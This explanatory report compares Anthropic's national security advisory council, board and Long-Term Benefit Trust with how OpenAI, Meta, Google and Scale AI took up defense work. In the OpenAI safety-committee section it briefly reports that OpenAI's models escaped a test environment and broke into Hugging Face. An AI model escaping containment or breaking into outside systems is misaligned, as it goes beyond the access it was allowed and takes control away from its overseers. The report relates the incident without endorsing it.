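# Anthropic's national security advisory council compared with other AI companies' defense moves

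## What is Anthropic's advisory council, and what power does it have?

Anthropic is a San Francisco AI company that develops the Claude language models. On August 27, 2025, it formed the National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, a group of eleven former senators and security officials who advise it on work for the US government and close allies. The members are outsiders and have no vote in the company's decisions.

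The main American AI developers were all moving toward defense work when Anthropic launched the council. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board. Meta had opened its Llama models to defense users, Google had dropped a pledge not to build weapons, and Scale AI, which started out preparing training data, was taking military contracts. Six months to the day after the council's launch, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) moved to exclude Anthropic as a supplier because the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

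### Members and tasks

Anthropic (2025) asked the council to help it find "high-impact applications" of AI in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. Members would also help deepen its partnerships with government and support the development of industry standards. The company tied the standards to a "race to the top", its phrase for competition in which firms push each other toward more responsible conduct. Work on standards might occasionally lead the council to recommend restraint, but its other tasks are to help find government uses for Claude and build the relationships needed to deliver them.

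Anthropic carefully balanced the council's membership between the parties, and several members have counterparts across party lines, as the full list in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* shows. Roy Blunt, a Republican, sat on the Senate's intelligence committee, and Jon Tester, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that writes the defense budget. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, in the first Trump administration, and Jill Hruby ran it under Biden. Josh Hodges was national security adviser to the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and Mike Kuiken held the same job with the Democrats' Senate leader, Chuck Schumer.

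Most of the other members held senior posts at federal agencies. David Cohen was deputy director of the CIA, Dave Luber headed cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, and Patrick Shanahan was acting secretary of defense. Christopher Fonzone was the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence and later led the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law permits. The eleventh member, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

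The council's eleven members know how government agencies work and buy, but none made a career in AI research. Some were still close to agency decisions when they joined. Hodges and Kuiken both sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Shanahan was on the board of Leidos, a large defense contractor, and Blunt was on the board of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company.

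### What Anthropic has left unsaid

Anthropic gave the council no vote and no right to review or veto government contracts before the company signs them. It did not say what members should do when another of their employers has a stake in one of those contracts. It also did not say whether it pays the members, how often they meet, or whether anyone outside the company will see their advice.

The council has as much influence as Anthropic's executives choose to give it. That could be considerable, since a former acting secretary of defense can get a chief executive's attention without having a vote. But nothing public requires the executives to ask for advice or follow it, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

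Anthropic promised to name more members "in the coming months", and Akash Sriram of Reuters reported that it planned to expand the council as its public-sector partnerships grew. More than fifteen months later, there appears to be no public announcement of a new member or a departure, and no public record of Anthropic using the council's advice on a contract, a product or a rule.

The closest evidence of the council's influence is an interview Hodges gave Fox News after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in early 2026 and Republicans attacked the company as "woke". Presenting the view as his own, he said that Anthropic was "putting America first" and that cutting it off "over vibes" would hand China a win. As a former aide to a Republican Speaker, he was a useful defender for Anthropic at the time, but the interview only shows a member supporting the company in public. The council's private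 advice to the company remains unknown.

### The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board of directors has legal authority over the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a company's board selects and oversees its leadership, especially the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. A board can therefore stop a contract or replace an executive who wants to sign it.

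In most companies, stockholders elect the directors. Anthropic has given much of that right to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances stockholders' returns against its public mission, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic.

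The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which earns it no money but lets it elect and remove certain directors. Under the original plan, which lawyers described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board later expanded to seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust formed a majority after Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

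That majority did not last long in practice, because one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Kreps's seat was still empty, which left three trust-appointed directors out of six and gave the chief executive the power to break ties.

Accounts of the trustees' power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic says only that the trust must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. loops supposes the notice is meant to let the trust respond through its directors, which would reconcile the two accounts. The trust agreement should settle the question, but it was still unpublished in early October.

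Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November stock-market listing, gives the trust authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, but otherwise no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing also denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who disliked a Pentagon contract could advise against it or try to persuade fellow trustees to replace directors, but could not cancel it.

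Anthropic also limited the trust's power by allowing a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent. The seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not pick. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

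### Fontaine's two roles

Richard Fontaine sits on both the council and the trust. He joined the trust in June 2025, less than three months before the council launched. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it cited his work at the National Security Council and the State Department, and his four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

Fontaine is both a council member and a trustee, so he can pass on what he hears from Cohen or Shanahan to the other trustees, who advise Anthropic's leadership and choose most of the company's directors. He can also tell the former officials on the council what worries the trustees.

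Fontaine's seat on the trust gives the council no share of the trust's authority. He votes as a trustee, bound by the trust's purpose, and the other ten members of the council have no say in how he votes. He also cannot decide anything alone. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust had four members and one empty seat in October 2026. The other three members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

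Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defense and technology, so half of the sitting trustees had ties to national security. People also move between the trust and the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

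### Government work before the council

Anthropic had been doing business with the government for more than a year when it formed the council. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models, for selected government agencies. It decided which rules to relax for each agency. An agency with an exception could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

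In November 2024, Anthropic formed a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing intelligence and military customers. Defense and intelligence agencies could now run Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon servers that the government had cleared for information up to the "secret" level. Anthropic was a young company with no classified computing of its own, and the partnership let it reach classified users through suppliers they already had.

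Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified material, followed in June 2025. A general-purpose model's caution hinders their work. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that refuse less often when given classified information and are better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, using the languages and dialects that matter to security agencies, and interpreting cybersecurity data for analysts.

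The largest step came that summer, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards to four developers of advanced models. OpenAI received the first in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received theirs in July. The office wanted prototypes that would apply the companies' most capable models to military and administrative problems.

Each award had a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most a contract may pay, and actual spending can fall far below it, though news reports often treated the figure as the price of the deal. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, it committed just under $2 million. The four ceilings total $800 million, which is a better measure of the Pentagon's interest than of the companies' revenue. The Pentagon was also trying out four competing suppliers on equal terms, so it did not have to depend on any one of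 them.

Anthropic was also courting civilian agencies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* noted that by August the company was offering Claude to federal agencies for a symbolic $1. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was already a customer.

### Advice or access?

Anthropic says the council exists to help the United States and allied democracies keep a technological advantage, and to ensure that AI is introduced responsibly into national security work. There is a reasonable case for such a council. Engineers in San Francisco know little about how an intelligence analyst handles sources or how a nuclear laboratory guards its data, and people who have run those institutions can tell them where a model would help and where it would do damage. According to Sriram, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind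 had announced a dedicated council of this kind.

Luke James of Tom's Hardware was less charitable. He read the council as Anthropic's way of "locking in its place" in a well-funded security sector that needs a lot of computing power. In his view, the former Energy Department and intelligence officials are there to secure chips and favorable policy. He thought the strategy was risky because ties to the Pentagon might put off some users and create political problems for the company.

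The timing only partly fits that reading. Anthropic won its Pentagon award six weeks before it announced the council, so the council cannot explain it. The council could still have helped the company turn a small prototype into lasting business, and two of its three published tasks amount to roughly that. If Anthropic also hoped that well-connected allies in both parties would protect it in a dispute with the government, they failed to do so in February 2026. That failure is weak evidence about its motives, though, because a company can seek access and not get it.

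Jacob Davis makes a broader criticism from the left in Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026). He argues that the security establishment already has a place in the body that elects most of Anthropic's board, so it did not have to buy influence over the company. His main example is Fontaine, who runs his think tank and is also the North American executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for senior officials, executives and academics. Davis sees the appointment as a sign that Anthropic is converging with the security establishment and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good by careful reasoning. He adds that the choice of trustees shows whom the company trusts to speak for humanity's interests.

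Davis is right to look at the trust, where a security expert's vote has some effect. Fontaine's presence there is deliberate, since Anthropic has listed national security among the trustees' fields of expertise from the beginning. One of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny, headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon. The directors fit Davis's argument less well, because none of the four in the trust's seats made his career in defense or intelligence. They are Narasimhan; Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

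## How did OpenAI bring in security officials and organize its government work?

OpenAI began its move toward defense by changing its usage policy. Until January 2024, the policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models, a phrase broad enough to cover administrative work as well as weapons. OpenAI then removed the phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. Military customers could now use the models for anything within those limits.

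OpenAI changed the rule for every customer, while Anthropic loosened its own rules five months later and only for selected agencies. OpenAI's weapons ban was still in force in June 2025, when SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025) described it as covering the development and control of weapons systems.

In August 2024, Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer AI services centered on OpenAI's GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). Arrangements like this can hide OpenAI's part in government work, because the contract may name only the partner.

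### A former NSA director on the board

On June 13, 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, to its board of directors. Until that February, he led both the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. He helped create Cyber Command and led it longer than anyone else.

OpenAI (2024) gave cybersecurity as its reason for bringing in Nakasone. It wanted help protecting its training supercomputers, customer data and model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves). It also expected him to advise on using AI to detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement did not mention selling to the military.

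Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance documents in 2013, rejected that explanation. He told people never to trust OpenAI and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*). He said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, but didn't name it. Presumably he meant surveillance. People type medical questions, office documents and private worries into ChatGPT, and an intelligence agency could learn a lot from this.

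Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* objected to how quickly the former NSA chief had moved from government to industry, and warned OpenAI against using safety concerns to "ram through" the appointment to its board. OpenAI had just lost several senior people who thought it was neglecting safety. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) also saw the appointment as an attempt to win over skeptics.

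The security argument for having Nakasone on OpenAI's board is good. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its developer's safeguards, and foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves. Few people know their methods better than a former NSA director. Snowden offered no evidence of a plan to share users' data, and none appears to have come out since. The government also has legal ways to demand such data from OpenAI without an ally on the board.

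The revolving-door objection is harder to answer, because Nakasone's contacts are useful to a company that sells to the government, whatever OpenAI's reason for appointing him. In April 2025, Altman told him at a public talk that OpenAI "really wants to engage in national security areas". The Pentagon award came two months later, though no public evidence connects Nakasone to it.

### The Safety and Security Committee

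Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had set up on May 28 (OpenAI, 2024). At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman, the chief executive, who therefore helped review his own company's safety decisions.

OpenAI strengthened the committee that September. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair. Nakasone stayed on with Adam D'Angelo, Quora's chief executive, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony general counsel. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders must brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee and the full board also gained the authority to delay a release until the company deals with their concerns.

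A corporate restructuring in October 2025 made that authority more secure. OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. The committee is now part of the Foundation's board, and it can require OpenAI Group to reduce a model's risks or stop its release. When OpenAI Group's own directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' profits.

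When O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter, for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, whether the committee had ever held up a release, he would not say. He later had to answer in court, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, where he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had slowed other releases. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, reports the testimony in its *Sept. 2026 update* (2026) and notes that Kolter described no pushback from the company.

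Not For Private Gain still doubts that the committee can keep up. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had taken a week to realize that its own models were responsible. The incident fell within the field for which OpenAI had recruited Nakasone. The committee is now overseeing the investigation, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had heard about earlier escapes.

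Nakasone still appears to hold both seats. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him as a director of the Foundation, and he also sits on OpenAI Group's board. Inside Philanthropy included him in its August 2026 guide to the Foundation's board. O'Brien named him as a committee member in November 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced his departure since.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. He also advises a Commerce Department center that evaluates advanced models, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

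The committee's power over defense contracts is much less clear than its power over releases. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could object to a particular customer or use. Nakasone's board seat may therefore matter more for military work than his committee seat. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract.

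### Anduril and defense against drones

In December 2024, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, which builds high-tech vehicles and other systems for the military. The companies planned to integrate OpenAI's systems with Anduril's database of drone threats, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*. They limited the work to drone defense, such as helping soldiers recognize and respond to incoming drones in time.

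Even so, the partnership came close to violating OpenAI's ban on weapons, because software that helps a crew decide which drone to shoot down plays a part in using a weapon. OpenAI could fairly reply that the target is a machine and the aim is to protect people. But much the same ability to interpret sensor data would also help a system that attacks, so the limit to defensive use depends on the partnership's terms and OpenAI's willingness to keep them.

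### OpenAI for Government

On June 16, 2025, OpenAI combined its government work in a new division called OpenAI for Government. The division took over ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT for public agencies, and existing work with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury.

OpenAI (2025) offered federal, state and local agencies its most capable models in secure environments, along with technical support and early notice of what it was developing. It also offered to build custom models for national security on a limited basis. The national laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons, were already using its models for scientific research and "national security readiness".

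The division's first new partnership was the Pentagon pilot, OpenAI's share of the awards four AI developers received that summer. The first payment was about $2 million, or 1% of the $200 million ceiling.

OpenAI and the Pentagon described the pilot differently. OpenAI emphasized administrative work, including helping service members get health care, making sense of purchasing data and supporting cyber defense. The Pentagon's contract notice covered "both warfighting and enterprise domains", and SiliconANGLE pointed out that OpenAI's announcement left out the word "warfighting". The accounts are compatible, since cyber defense helps a military fight. OpenAI also required every use to comply with its usage policies, but it had written those policies itself and had already revised them once to allow military customers.

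Former officials helped run the new division. Katrina Mulligan leads its national security work, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*. She was previously chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, the Army secretary under Biden. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against moves from government to industry, counted 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, more than at any other AI company on its list.

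In June 2025 the Army Reserve swore in Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief, as lieutenant colonels. They joined a new unit of technology executives that advises on military uses of AI. MeriTalk reported that the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate possible conflicts of interest because the executives had kept their industry jobs.

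OpenAI's security work has since grown beyond the pilot. In February 2026 it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. By November it was also supplying NATO, which had used as many as 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) a month for cyber defense, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

### Dan Driscoll

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization, a role it created for him. He had left his post as Army secretary two months earlier, after 18 months in the job and long-running tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

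Driscoll advises OpenAI's leaders and outside partners on using AI for national security and cybersecurity, especially among US allies. OpenAI also wants him to explain to its teams what security institutions need. He has firsthand knowledge of recent Army operations and purchasing, and while in office he traveled around Europe to negotiate over the war in Ukraine.

Gwanhoo Lee, who studies information technology at American University, thought the job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. He told Rogelberg that OpenAI was following a trend of hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with the government. The concern has some basis, because as Army secretary Driscoll pushed the Pentagon to replace custom-built software with commercial products, and he now works for a company that sells them. No one appears to have publicly alleged that he favored OpenAI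 while in office. But an official who hopes to work in an industry has a reason to please it before he leaves, and Driscoll's two jobs were only two months apart.

Federal law bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but it generally doesn't stop them from advising a company that sells to that department. OpenAI's emphasis on allies also gives Driscoll plenty to do elsewhere. It's unclear how much he can help OpenAI gain access to the Pentagon while Hegseth runs it. He may have better access to the White House, since he was a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*).

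### Tools for the overseers

In August 2026, OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits to the public bodies that check how governments use AI for security. It announced the money in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*. These bodies often have small staffs and cannot read through the records of a system that handles thousands of documents an hour. The initiative followed from principles for security work that OpenAI had published in July.

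OpenAI also plans to test tools that let authorized reviewers trace an AI-assisted decision. A reviewer could see what information went into the model, what came out and which other software the model used. Where feasible, the tools would work with other companies' models. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and their findings, and only authorized officials would see them.

This could fix a real weakness, because reviewers who can't reconstruct how a model contributed to a decision have little chance of finding mistakes in it. But $5 million is a small sum to spread over a year and several institutions, and part of it comes as credit for OpenAI's products. Overseers who come to depend on those products may find it awkward to criticize OpenAI. They can also examine only the records that agencies keep and agree to show them.

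### Director, adviser or council member

Nakasone, Driscoll and the members of Anthropic's council all brought government experience to an AI company, but on very different terms. Patrick Shanahan, the former acting secretary of defense, is the example from the council here.

| | Director (Nakasone) | Paid adviser (Driscoll) | Outside council member (Shanahan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Votes on the company's affairs and can help replace its chief executive; his committee can stop a release | Only what OpenAI's managers delegate to him | No vote and no veto |
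| **Legal duty to the company** | Duties of care and loyalty; on safety and security, must put the mission first | Duties that come with his job and contract | No special duty made public |
| **Visibility to the public** | Seats are public; deliberations are confidential | Title and tasks are public; advice is private | Name and the council's tasks are public; advice is private |

Driscoll has less formal authority than Nakasone but may have more influence on OpenAI's daily work for security agencies. He can talk to the teams that build the products, while Nakasone serves part-time and votes on what reaches the board. Nakasone has the advantage when the company's leaders disagree with him. They can ignore Driscoll's advice, as Anthropic's executives can ignore Shanahan's, but they cannot stop a director from voting against them. Nakasone still needs other directors' votes to win.

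A director's legal duties also give outsiders some recourse. Stockholders can sue directors who put their own interests ahead of the company's, and the attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation fails in its mission. Outsiders would find it much harder to hold Driscoll or Shanahan to account for bad advice, which they would probably never hear about.

In practice, outsiders learn little about any of the three. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it must publish its directors' pay, but no such rule covers its council. At OpenAI, even the committee's two formal requests for a delay became public only because Kolter had to testify.

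## How did Meta, Google and Scale AI open their technology to defense?

Meta and Google moved toward defense by changing their own rules, and Scale AI by taking military contracts. Outsiders can follow these moves more easily than the work of Anthropic's council, because the rules and most of the contract values are public.

### Meta's exception for defense

On November 4, 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. Llama is open-weight, so anyone who accepts Meta's license can download a model's trained parameters and run it without Meta's involvement. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named fourteen partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Palantir, Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents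 so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses.

Meta's usage policy seemed to forbid much of this, since it barred people from using Llama 3 for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The ban is part of a list of activities that risk death or injury, so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover repairing a cargo plane, but that would be much harder to argue about planning an attack. Assaad (2024) wrote in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that the decision appeared to violate the policy and created a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama.

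Meta kept the ban and made exceptions to it. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban's wording, and Meta invites government agencies with a prohibited use to write in for a case-by-case decision in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. When Anthropic made exceptions for selected agencies, it listed uses it would still refuse, but Meta doesn't appear to have published a similar list for the agencies it exempts. Clegg wrote only that countries using AI for national security are responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international law.

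Clegg's main argument was that one global standard for open models would emerge, as Linux and Android had in their fields, and that it should be American rather than Chinese. This suited Meta, since some people in Washington thought that releasing models openly handed American technology to rivals. Meyer (2024) also pointed out that US export restrictions can apply to open-source encryption software unless its makers let anyone pass it on freely. Llama's license has conditions, so Meta would not want the government to treat AI the same way.

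### The Chinese military chatbot

Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters had published a good example for those critics. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army. They had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on specialized examples) to answer military questions and help process intelligence. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

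Reports differ on which model they used. Pomfret and Pang named Llama 2 13B but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names Llama-13B, which fits the date better. Both models were old by late 2024.

ChatBIT's abilities are also unclear. Its developers reported that it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called their 100,000 military dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in an ordinary training run. That comparison is a little unfair because fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch. Still, the paper is stronger evidence that the Chinese military was interested in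 Llama than that it gained an advantage from it. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker who had used Llama 2 for electronic warfare work.

Meta called any use by the People's Liberation Army unauthorized. The defense work began before the Reuters story, though the story may have influenced the date of Meta's announcement. Scale had spent much of the previous year adapting Llama for the military. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that officials were already trying the adapted model on classified networks when Meta announced the exception.

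### What Meta can enforce after a download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check what customers ask for, refuse requests and close accounts. Meta loses these options when someone downloads Llama. Meta says in its FAQ that it can't see what developers put into a downloaded model or what comes out. Developers can also retrain the model to answer questions that Meta trained it to refuse.

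Meta can enforce the Llama license only by legal means. The license is a contract, so Meta can end a violator's right to use Llama or sue, but it first has to learn of the violation, and it asks people to report violations by email. The threat of legal action might somewhat deter an American contractor, which has assets that a court can reach and may want Meta's help later. It would hardly deter a Chinese military institute, because Meta can't delete the institute's copy and would struggle to enforce a judgment. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, made the same point about ChatBIT, noting that people can modify a released model for purposes its developer prohibits.

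The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer it catches breaking its rules, but that doesn't guarantee it will enforce them well. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of ten leading developers. All ten published rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

Llama appeals to militaries partly because Meta lacks control over it. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, emphasized that governments can run Llama without sending sensitive data to an outside AI provider. They can fine-tune it on secret material and install it on devices in the field. They also don't have to worry that Meta will switch it off during a dispute.

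Meta had allowed national security uses of Llama in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom since late 2024. In September 2025 Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, announced that Meta was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and EU institutions. But Meta's standard terms don't allow companies based in the EU to use Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, so a French defense contractor would need special permission or an older, text-only Llama.

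### Headsets with Anduril

Meta's work with Anduril goes further than licensing a model. In May 2025 the two companies announced plans to develop headsets and other wearable devices for American soldiers. The devices are meant to put information from drones and other sensors into a soldier's field of view. That October, Anduril presented a family of these devices called EagleEye.

The partnership also reunited Palmer Luckey with his former employer. Luckey founded the headset company Oculus, sold it to Facebook (now Meta) in 2014, left in 2017 and then co-founded Anduril. In June 2025, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, joined the same Army reserve unit as Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI the year before.

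Kaplan called the program the largest of its kind to give soldiers "enhanced perception and decision-making capabilities". Meta supplies Llama as a general model and can say that others decide how to use it, but it can less easily say so about equipment it is helping to design for combat troops.

### Google and Project Maven

Google had taken the opposite course in 2018. It was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage, and more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends. Dozens resigned, Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google then said it would not renew the contract.

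On June 7, 2018, Google published seven principles for its AI work and a list of four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technology mainly meant to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

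Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions. Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Greene (2018) told customers in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would give up certain government contracts but do everything else it could for the military.

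Google's weapons pledge was open to argument in cases like Maven. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is not a weapon, but an officer can use it to choose what to bomb. Google kept the right to decide whether such software "directly" helps to injure people, which depends on how many human decisions come between the software's output and the injury.

### The end of the pledge

Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in Google's post *Responsible AI*. The new principles replaced the old ones with broad commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration. The post doesn't contain the word "weapons".

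Google kept parts of the old list in a weaker form but dropped the specific promises about weapons and surveillance. It still promises to weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new text also includes a promise of "appropriate human oversight", as the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) noted. An employee who objected to a weapons contract in 2018 could point to a rule against it, but would now have to persuade managers that they had weighed the benefits and risks wrongly.

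Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks for it. The second was the global competition for leadership in AI. They believed democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to protect people and support national security.

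The spread of AI is a fair reason for Google to revise its principles but a weak one for dropping the weapons pledge, because a company can refuse to build weapons however common the underlying technology becomes. The argument from competition does apply to weapons. If democratic armies need the best AI to deter their rivals, a leading developer that refuses to help makes deterrence harder. But they may not have needed Google in particular, since OpenAI, Microsoft and others were already willing to supply them.

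Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that Google had dropped its commitment without asking its employees or the public, although staff had long opposed building weapons. Employees were also in a weaker position than in 2018, since the company had fired about 50 workers in 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Human Rights Watch was troubled that an industry leader had abandoned its self-imposed limits. It warned that AI can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for life-and-death decisions in war, and argued that the change showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law.

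Dropping the pledge removed a stated reason for Google to refuse to build weapons, but it did not commit the company to building any. What Google then agreed to do has to be judged from its contracts. It was one of four companies to win a Pentagon award that July, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that Google's Gemini model was also in the Pentagon's AI portal before ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it in August 2026. The 2018 principles would probably have allowed an office assistant for Pentagon staff too, so the terms Google accepted from the Pentagon in 2026 are a better test of what changed.

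### Scale AI as a military contractor

Scale AI, founded in 2016, labels data for training AI, tests models and adapts them for particular customers. In early 2024, it listed the model developers Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among its customers, alongside the US Army. By then it had worked for the military for years, including under a $90.8 million Army contract from 2020.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell general models to the public, so they need rules that cover everyone and must decide when to relax them for the military. Scale can build a product for military users from the start, but it often uses another company's model and then needs that company's permission. Meta's exception was therefore important to Defense Llama, Scale's first well-known military model, which Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) introduced on the same day as the exception.

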